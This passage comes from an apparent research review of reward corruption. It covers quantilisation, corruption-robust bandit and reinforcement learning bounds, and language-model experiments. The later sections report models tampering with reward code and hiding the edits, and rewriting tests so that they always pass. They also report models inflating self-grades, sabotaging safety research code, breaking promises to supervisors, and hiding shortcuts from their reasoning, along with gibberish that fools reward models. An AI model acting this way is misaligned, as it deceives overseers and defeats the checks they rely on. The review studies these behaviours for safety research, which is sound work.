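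Designers can restore a fair sample by waiting until the agent has acted, then choosing at random which rounds to check against records the agent cannot alter. This gets harder when the damage is irreversible, or when the only trustworthy check is a special test that looks different from ordinary work.

### Choosing at random among good options

When neither cross-checking nor audits are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent optimise less strongly for observed reward. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

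The guarantee relies on the earlier assumptions that good states are common and that the agent can stay wherever it likes. With n states, at least (1 − δ)·n of them reach the threshold. At most q of these are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The rest are worth at least δ. The agent's average true reward per round is therefore at least

δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)·n)).

A higher threshold improves the honest options but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives

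regret per round ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

The bound is about 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1 per cent are, and 0.53 if 10 per cent are. In the earlier example with a hundred rooms and two false readings, the quantiliser loses at most 0.26 per round on average, whereas the other agents could lose 0.99.

Randomising helps because the states a maximiser seeks out are the corrupt ones. It would not help if corruption affected states at random. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over the states they lead to. Suppose one action leads to a room with an accurate observed reward just under 1, and 99 actions lead to a room with a corrupt observed reward of 1. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt room. A quantiliser chooses between the two rooms, so it has an even chance of ending up in either.

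Everitt and colleagues tried this on the grid of 25 tiles where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. Goal tiles were worth 0.9, and all the others except the corrupt one were worth 0.1. The table gives average true reward after a million steps:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
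| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The formula recommends a δ of 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25. This works well with four goal tiles and badly with one. The theorem does not cover the single-goal grid, since it assumes that at least five tiles are worth 0.8 or more. The result is still strange, because all three thresholds admit only the goal tile and the corrupt tile, so each should give an average of about 0.45. The paper does not explain why the averages differ so much. Individual runs also differ widely, because an agent that draws the corrupt tile stays there for good.

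For tasks where an agent cannot earn reward by standing still, the paper gives a general version of quantilisation that chooses among whole policies. It ensures that these policies get their reward from different states, since otherwise many of them might get it from the same corrupt state. This version is impractical because it requires estimating the value of every policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further concerns. Designers can always raise the threshold for a little more performance, until the agent suddenly fails, and a quantilising agent has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilise.

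### When gibberish outscores good answers

Quantilisation depends on corrupt options being rare among those that score well. For the reward models that developers use to train language models, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, give reason to doubt this. They compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 with meaningless text on two reward models, one of which (the Llama-based one) had ranked first on a leading benchmark. The average scores were:

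| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random gibberish | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish, method 1 | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, method 2 | +43.78 | +14.81 |

On the Llama-based model, 97.6 per cent of the gibberish from one method and all of it from the other scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. None of the random gibberish did. High-scoring gibberish therefore seems rare among random strings, but an optimiser given only the scores can find it reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran their search without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so ordinary training is less likely to drift that far.

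A quantiliser can fail even when corrupt strings are rare, because good answers are rarer still. On the Qwen-based model, 1 per cent of the random gibberish scored higher than the GPT-5 answer. If 1 per cent of states were corrupt and good states were common, the bound would limit regret to 0.19. But a random string is almost never a good answer, so high-scoring gibberish must far outnumber good answers. A quantiliser that chose uniformly among all high-scoring strings would almost always pick gibberish.

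A more sensible version of the quantiliser would draw its candidates from a language model that writes ordinary text. Suppose that model produces high-scoring gibberish once in a million responses, and the quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent. At most one pick in 10,000 is then gibberish. This protection depends on the model rarely producing gibberish. If developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the same model's score, gibberish may no longer be rare among the candidates.

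## Whether the bandit defences carry over to larger learners and human feedback

Most of the bandit algorithms described so far keep a separate average reward for each arm. A language model has too many possible answers for that, so its training has to generalise from the answers people have rated to the ones they haven't. Generalising also spreads errors. A robot whose sensor failed in the only damp room it has visited may misjudge every damp room in the house.

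### Giving unfamiliar observations less weight

In a linear bandit, the learner generalises by using regression to estimate how much each of the d known features contributes to an option's reward. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* describes a way to protect this regression, called uncertainty weighting. For an option with feature vector x, the learner's uncertainty is

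U(x) = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where the matrix Σ records how much data the learner has about each combination of features. U is high for combinations it has rarely tried. The new observation then counts in the regression with weight

w = min{1, α/U(x)}.

A reward that is wrong by c can move the estimate by at most |c| · w · U(x), on a scale that counts errors more heavily where the learner has more data. The weight keeps w · U(x) at or below α, so a total corruption of C can move the estimate by at most αC. The paper sets α to about √d/C when the noise has a typical size of 1. With 25 features and C = 100, α is 0.05:

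| Uncertainty before the observation | Weight | Largest effect of a false reward | Largest effect without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

All the corruption together can then move the estimate by at most 5, about as much as ordinary noise does. In earlier analyses without these weights, the limit was 100.

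The resulting regret is on the order of d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is 25,000 points plus 2,500 for the corruption. The earlier bound had a corruption term of dC√T, or 2.5 million points, which is more than a learner could lose in that many rounds with rewards between 0 and 1.

The drawback is slower learning. In this example, the first observation of an unfamiliar option counts for only a twentieth of a normal one. If the learner keeps choosing that option, its observations reach full weight after about 760 of them. The weights therefore limit the damage from a few surprising rewards, but if a tampering action shows a false reward every time, that reward also eventually gets full weight.

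### Decisions in sequence

Most tasks take more than one step. In the episodic version of the problem, the learner takes H steps, collects rewards along the way and then starts again. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) lets an adversary pick C episodes and replace all their rewards and transitions (the probabilities that determine which state comes next). In the worst case, every learner loses on the order of CH points, or 2,000 for 100 corrupted episodes of 20 steps.

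Arm elimination works badly here because the learner must reach the state where a late action matters before it can test that action. Suppose a robot can reach a room only by making 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions it has not yet ruled out. If it chooses at random, it gets there about once in a million episodes. Layered elimination has a related problem, since the slow copies may never visit the states where the fast copies go wrong. Lykouris and colleagues solve this by letting a slower copy take over partway through an episode, in whatever state a faster copy has reached.

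Their bound multiplies the usual regret by C, the number of corrupted episodes. On a grid with 25 tiles and four actions, the main term without corruption is on the order of 10,000 points over a million steps, ignoring factors that depend on H. A hundred corrupted episodes raise it to about a million, the most the learner could lose.

Counting whole episodes is also crude, because an episode with one slightly wrong reading counts as much as one in which everything is false. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises this. For small, finite problems, it gives the first bound in which corruption only adds to the regret, although the added term still grows like C². *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduces the total regret over T episodes to the order of √T + C, without knowing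 C. For a million episodes and C = 1,000, √T + C is 2,000, while C² is a million.

Wei and colleagues measure corruption by how much it changes the value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to. The largest change for any state and action determines how much an episode adds to the total corruption, C, so small errors add little. When C is unknown, their method runs several learners that assume different amounts of corruption and compares their performance.

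Corrupted transitions are much harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If the transitions stay fixed, a learner can keep its regret on the order of √T even when an adversary sets every reward. But this is corrupted regret, which is also low for the robot in the shower. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) gives a bound that grows only with the square root of the corruption, but the same caution applies. If an adversary can also change the transitions in every episode, no learner can in general avoid regret that grows in proportion to T.

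In all these models, each episode starts afresh. This suits a simulator, where designers can restore the robot's sensor between episodes so that tampering in one does not affect the next. But if the robot rewires its sensor in episode 5 and nobody repairs it, every later episode is corrupt and C again grows with T.

### Comparisons between answers

The dueling bandit is the bandit problem that matches the comparisons used to train reward models. In each round, the learner picks two answers and sees only which one the rater prefers. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, add an adversary that sees both answers and the true preference before deciding whether to reverse the label. C is the number of reversed labels. This strong adversary seems the right model for a malicious rater, who reads both answers before choosing.

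Di and colleagues assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the difference between two rewards determines how likely people are to prefer one answer, as in an ordinary reward model. Their algorithm uses the same kind of weights as before, now based on the learner's uncertainty about the difference between the two answers. Its regret, which counts the shortfall of both answers, is on the order of

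(d√T + dC)/κ.

They prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. The curve is nearly flat when one answer is far better, because raters almost always choose it. Their labels then give little information about how much better it is.

The bound therefore allows a larger loss per reversed label when rewards vary widely. If rewards never differ by more than 2, κ is about 0.105, and with 25 features the bound allows a loss on the order of 240 points for each reversed label. If rewards can differ by 6, κ is about 0.0025 and the allowed loss rises to about 10,000 points. A second algorithm, designed for this curve, removes κ from the part of the bound that grows with √T. The corruption term still contains κ, because an adversary can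 save its reversals for the comparisons where the curve is flattest.

The algorithms also need to know C or an upper bound on it. Di and colleagues tested their approach only on synthetic data.

Developers often collect all their comparisons before training, so corruption is naturally described as a share of the dataset. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes linear rewards and lets an attacker alter a share ε of the data in any way. It notes that in closely related problems, the best possible guarantees worsen in proportion to ε.

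*RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes policies that generate their actions with a diffusion model, using an estimate of the share of labels that are corrupted. Normally, each label rules out the policies that disagree with it. If the designers think at most 10 per cent of 1,000 labels are wrong, *RoDiF* rules out a policy only if it disagrees with more than 100 of them.

### From known features to neural networks

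A reward model learns its features during training rather than starting with a known list. Even if we ignore this and treat only its last layer as the learner, with 4,096 fixed features (a common width for a medium-sized language model), d√T is smaller than T only after about 16.8 million comparisons, and that leaves out the factor κ. Each false label would add another 4,096 to the bound. With a million comparisons, the bound would exceed the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

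*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends the weights to nonlinear functions, for both bandits and sequential decisions. It measures uncertainty by how much two functions can disagree about a new case if both fit the earlier ones. In the regret bound, the *eluder dimension* replaces d. It is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which each can still be a surprise after the earlier ones. The corruption term is the eluder dimension times C.

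For quadratic functions of 25 features, the dimension is on the order of 625, ignoring a logarithm. If a learner could give each prompt any reward regardless of what it had learned about the others, the dimension would equal the number of prompts and the bound would be useless. A neural network generalises between prompts, but the classes for which Ye and colleagues cite a small dimension are much simpler than a deep network. Their algorithm is also efficient only if the learner can solve the weighted regression, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network.

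Many of these algorithms also rely on optimism, choosing the option that could plausibly be best. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) points out that optimism can fail badly with general function classes. Its alternative fits a reward function to batches of past data only about log T times over T rounds, which is closer to how developers train networks. The paper also extends this method to corrupted rewards. But the basic guarantee assumes that one of the functions the learner can represent is exactly right and that the fitting procedure finds a function close to it.

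The bounds also leave out how much the effect of corrupted reward can vary between language models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on 2,048 problems per subject, with some of the correct answers replaced by wrong ones. For each affected problem, they sampled 96 responses from the model and rewarded its most common wrong answer instead of the right one. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models reached high observed reward but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong answers.

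The share of false rewards therefore did not determine the damage. A worst-case bound would have been far too pessimistic for the Qwen models. The damage presumably depends heavily on what a model learned before reinforcement learning, which these regret bounds do not account for.

### Careless and poisoned ratings

The corruption model fits bad ratings better than it fits tampering. Bad ratings come from people outside the learner, so a more capable learner does not cause more of them unless it starts to influence its raters. Developers can also estimate how common bad ratings are by asking careful raters to re-rate a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 1,000 gives the share of bad ratings to within about 4.3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

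That estimate is only as accurate as the careful raters. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers agreed with the original raters on only 63 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences, and that Wu's own participants agreed with its labels 56 per cent of the time. Many of these disagreements may be matters of taste.

A steady rate of carelessness also makes C grow with the size of the dataset. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong and there are 25 features, the term dC is already a quarter of T. But the bound assumes that an adversary chooses the worst labels to reverse, and random mistakes do much less harm. If people prefer the better answer with probability q, and a share p of labels are reversed at random, the observed probability is

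p + q(1 − 2p).

With q = 0.73 and p = 0.3, this is 0.59. The better answer still wins most comparisons, so with enough data the reward model can rank the two correctly, although the difference between their scores falls from about 1 to 0.37. An attacker could reverse the ranking by changing slightly more than 23 per cent of the labels for this kind of comparison. If such comparisons make up 1 per cent of the dataset, that is about 0.23 per cent of all labels.

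Wu's experiments show the same difference between random and targeted errors. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, reversing up to 50 per cent of the labels at random. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 per cent of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. Accuracy, the measure that developers usually check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

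Wu then reversed 30 per cent of the labels in two ways. Reversing the clearest comparisons left most of the signal intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. Careless raters probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. Uncertainty weighting would not necessarily help with these mistakes, since two answers can be almost equally good and still have features that the learner knows well.

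In a further test, the reward models selected the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. When half the labels were reversed, the selected answers scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels, the closest available measure of true reward. The observed reward, which is the corrupted model's own score, still rose as the number of answers increased.

Raters may not notice when their labels are switched. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not object in 91 per cent of 200 such cases, and some explained why the rejected answer was better. This suggests that asking raters to justify their choices would be a poor way to catch a program that mixed up the labels. Wu made the swaps deliberately, so the 91 per cent figure does not measure how often ordinary labels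 are wrong.

### Errors in the software

Such a programming error affected the scores in UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset of ratings. People found it only by inspecting examples by hand, months after the dataset's release. Wu reports that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. A corruption bound applies directly to this error, which no attacker or learner caused, but the bound is of little use when nearly half the labels are wrong.

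A subtler error would be to apply a penalty meant for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model might then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

Invented numbers show why a regret bound would miss the problem. Suppose a shortcut passes the tests and earns an observed reward of 0.8, although its true reward is 0, and the mistaken penalty takes off 0.5 when the model mentions the shortcut:

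| | True reward | Observed reward without the penalty | Observed reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The penalty brings the observed reward for mentioned shortcuts closer to the true reward, so it reduces corruption by the usual measure. If the model responds by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them, its regret does not change, because each shortcut loses 0.7 points whether or not the model mentions it.

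The developers are still worse off, because they can no longer tell from the model's reasoning when it has taken a shortcut. Regret measures only lost reward, so it doesn't count this loss of evidence.

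## What experiments with language models show about tampering and reward-seeking

The agents in REALab had to carry blocks around to change their reward. A language model that writes and runs programs can sometimes edit the program that scores it. Since 2024, researchers have given models this kind of access, or less direct ways to influence their reward, and counted how often the models misused them.

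### From flattery to editing the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test in which researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. In the final environment, which the researchers used only for testing, the model could edit a version of its own code to raise its reward.

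The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Further training to make the model harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model to stop flattering reduced tampering substantially, but it still tampered more often than the comparison model.

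These results weaken one part of Turner's case. Training cannot directly reinforce an act that a model has never tried, but here the rewards for flattery and false checklists evidently made an untried act more likely. The model very rarely tampered, though, and the researchers had set up the experiment to encourage tampering by rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad for planning. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) also points out that the edited files played no part in the model's training, so tampering never increased the reward used to train it.

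### Rewriting the tests during training

Tampering did increase reward in Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

Both models tried rewriting the tests from the first training step. For about ten steps, most attempts failed because the models' own programs could not pass the new tests. The models then tried honest solutions for about 15 steps, but the problems were usually too hard. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. This soon became their main strategy, and the same sequence occurred in all five runs of each model.

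The rewards explain much of it. A model that honestly solves one problem in ten earns 0.8 points on average if all its programs compile, while a failed rewrite earns 0.5 and a successful one earns 3.5. Training therefore discouraged rewriting until the models found a rewrite that worked.

On easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. Incentive calculations like Baum's would predict this, but it also fits Turner's account, since the models were already trying to tamper when training began. Phi, which was better at programming, tampered less here, which complicates the idea that ability makes tampering more likely. This pattern may not hold if developers give more capable models harder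 problems.

Wu and Tang also measured how closely the models' internal activity matched three concepts, which were taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation. The match with shortcuts tracked tampering most closely, and the other two tracked it more weakly and less consistently. This pattern looks more like opportunism than a plan to control the grader. Wu and Tang describe the set-up as a stress test, since developers can usually deny a model access to its tests.

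### Models that grade themselves

Some training methods have a model judge its own work, which gives it a simpler way to raise its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin by proving when this makes tampering the best policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one tampering action is always available and always gives an observed reward of 1, and that no honest action gives more than r on average, where r is below 1.

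With a discount factor of γ, tampering at every step earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. Working honestly for one step and then tampering earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r.

This is positive for every discount factor, so making the agent short-sighted does not help when the tampering action is always within reach.

Africa and Ting then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in a sentence. They compared three arrangements:

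- In the control, an external score of the answer was the reward.
- In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the "self-grade" arrangement, the model's grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade arrangement rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the amount by which the average grade exceeded the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when grades determined the reward and about 0.55 when they did not. Ordinary overconfidence therefore accounts for more than half of the inflation, and the link to reward adds about 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was about 0.20 with the link and roughly zero or negative without it.

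The policy-gradient formula may explain why the summaries did not improve. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the baseline is also close to 1, so the advantage is close to zero and training hardly changes the answers. But Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

This experiment favours the view that tampering follows from an incentive, because the honest and self-grade arrangements differed only in whether the grade counted. It does not show that the models wanted reward, because they already gave themselves high grades when nothing depended on it, so training had many such grades to reinforce. The experiment also fits a bandit guarantee poorly, because total corruption grows for as long as training lasts. Africa and Ting tested only small models and a very easy way to tamper, and they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference, which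 can give a good summary a low score.

### When accurate ratings teach the wrong preference

A model can also influence its reward without altering a grade or a test. Developers usually collect human preferences by asking people to compare the model's own answers, so the model determines what they compare.

Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". Nearly half were good answers that mentioned "AI", even where it was irrelevant, and the rest were poorer answers that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model used in place of human raters, then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt to train the reward model.

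In 41 per cent of the pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12 per cent. Human raters produced similar figures, 36 and 1.3 per cent. They were choosing for quality, and GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the keyword in 79 per cent of pairs with otherwise similar content. But the reward model learned to favour the keyword, and scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 77 per cent of pairs with similar content. Training the language model with these preferences then raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19 to 100 per cent.

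A simpler version of the experiment had no trigger words, and 45.4 per cent of the model's answers mentioned AI. The reward model picked the highest-scoring of several answers. The last column gives the share that would mention AI if such answers always beat the others, assuming the same starting rate for every prompt:

| Answers to choose from | Observed share mentioning AI | Share if these answers always won |
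|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

Selection therefore increased the bias nearly as fast as possible. The method also worked for brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias did not grow. Outside reward models that gave the keyword no extra reward still increased the bias, because the keyword appeared in the better answers.

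The raters made few mistakes. Di and colleagues, in their work on dueling bandits, measure corruption by the number of reversed labels. By that measure there was almost no corruption here, and the bound from Di and colleagues would add almost no loss. The answers even improved by the raters' standard. The damage appears only if the true reward counts irrelevant keywords, advertising or propaganda as harmful, and the raters were not asked about those.

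Hahm and colleagues distinguish this from reward tampering because it strengthens a bias and does not maximise reward. It still counts as tampering in the causal sense, because the model's own answers caused the reward model's error. For another model trained on the same data, the error would come from outside, as in poisoning. Hahm and colleagues tested this by training two models whose answers had shown no link between the keyword and quality. At the point where each model gave its best answers, the share of answers mentioning AI had risen from 10 to 21 per cent for one and from 11 to 15 per cent for the other. The data therefore did much more harm to the model that produced it, which suggests that the source of corruption can matter even when the labels are identical. The models also differed in size and family, so the comparison is not exact.

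Two reward models designed to resist spurious features held the share of biased answers to 59 and 67 per cent, but they also improved answer quality less. The resulting answers beat the original model's 64 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent for a design that let the bias reach 100 per cent. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training would produce it.

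### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used coding environments from the company's own training. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in documents or in its prompt. Some of these methods were tampering in the strict sense, such as making the test program exit early with a code that means success.

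The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave on tasks where nobody had rewarded misconduct. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not in longer tasks with tools.

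One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on almost every task, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that the other misconduct came largely from how the model interpreted the cheating. If developers forbid cheating and then reward it, they may be training a general willingness to do forbidden things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of reframing as a partial remedy and cites later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

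Regret cannot measure the difference that the reframing makes. Suppose two models each attempt 10,000 programming tasks. Honest work has a true reward of 0.6, while a cheat has a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1. Both models cheat on 99 per cent of the tasks, but only one was told that cheating is acceptable. Each has a regret of 5,940 points and a total reward corruption of 9,900 points. If one later sabotages safety research 12 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent, no one could have predicted that difference from those totals.

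Designers could extend the calculation to include the later tasks and give sabotage a low true reward. Regret would then include the harm, but only after it had happened. A bound based on the training rewards would still be the same for both models, because the sentence in the prompt changed none of those rewards. In a bandit, a false reward for one arm affects only how the learner rates that arm. Even in the linear models, an error spreads only through features specified beforehand, and these don't usually include whether the learner was told not to do something.

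This experiment therefore supports treating false rewards as bad training data rather than as lost points, which is close to Turner's position. It also supports concerns about advanced agents, since a model that learns to cheat in training may become less likely to accept human control. The main limitation is that the researchers supplied information about the cheats, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often models would find them unaided.

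### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments establishes whether a model seeks reward. A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same way as one that tries to satisfy its developers, as long as the grader and the developers favor the same behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that graders and developers favored different behavior.

The method uses about 4,600 invented documents for each party's preference, written as news articles, memos, academic papers and so on. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards a certain coding style and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences reversed. Let R be the share of programs that use the style. The measure is

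logit R(grader wants it, leaders do not) − logit R(leaders want it, grader does not),

where logit means the log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe both parties' preferences because models otherwise infer the missing one. After reading only that EU law required a style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders inferred that the leaders wanted it too. When the documents described both preferences, the method generally identified whom a model had been trained to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader's preference on three of four sets of tasks.

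Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, covering three coding styles, every pairing of four parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two.

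In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other reversed this. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
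|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early version. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

The late version was using its beliefs about what the grader would reward to decide what to do. A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what could not produce these results, because the habit would remain when the documents changed. This is the best evidence here for reward-seeking, and it counts against the expectation that ordinary training will not produce it. But it falls short of what Turner asked for, because nobody tested whether the model would give up the task to control the reward signal itself. The method also does not show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something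 else.

The same method gives some evidence that rewarded cheating makes models more attentive to graders in general. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger shifts went beyond repeating the cheat the models had learned.

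The evidence of growth during training comes from only one run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on millions of words may also change more than the intended belief. Negative results are hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method repeatedly before the models reliably used what they had read. So the lack of a systematic shift towards the grader in the test of Olmo 3 may mean that Olmo differs from o3, or that the test missed the effect.

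Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from models' reasoning and internal activity. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that the model was thinking about grading when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A model can think about its grader without making a high grade its main goal, but these findings make it more plausible that reward plays some part in how current models decide what to do.

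### Why reward-seeking might spread

If reward-seeking grows during training, developers need to know whether it earns more reward than other approaches or merely accompanies something else that does. Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on artificial traits, using traits whose link to the quality of an action they could adjust. A trait had no effect on reward, but it became more common when it accompanied actions that earned more reward and rarer when it accompanied worse ones. The keyword "AI" spread through Hahm and colleagues' model in much the same way.

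Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to give researchers shared quantities for comparing and testing verbal arguments about why traits spread, and its developers tested it on several training set-ups and models. Applying such a method to o3 might show whether siding with the grader spread because it worked across many environments, as the framework's prediction about varied training suggests, or because it accompanied general competence.

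The Price equation cannot settle that question by itself, because for a fixed scoring rule it is true by arithmetic whatever the cause. If best-of-two selection raises the share of answers with a keyword from 45 to 65 per cent, the covariance will be 0.20 whether the reward model gives higher scores for the keyword itself or for something else in the answers that contain it. Researchers have to separate the two explanations by experiment, as Hahm and colleagues did when they made the answers equally good. The prediction about variety is more informative because it could turn out to be false. Developers could test it by training one copy of a model on a few environments and another on many, with the same amount of computation, and then measuring how strongly each copy favours the grader.

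### Do the newest models cheat less?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more encouraging results. Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety, measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

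The tracker gives the figure for Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal gives those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
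| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

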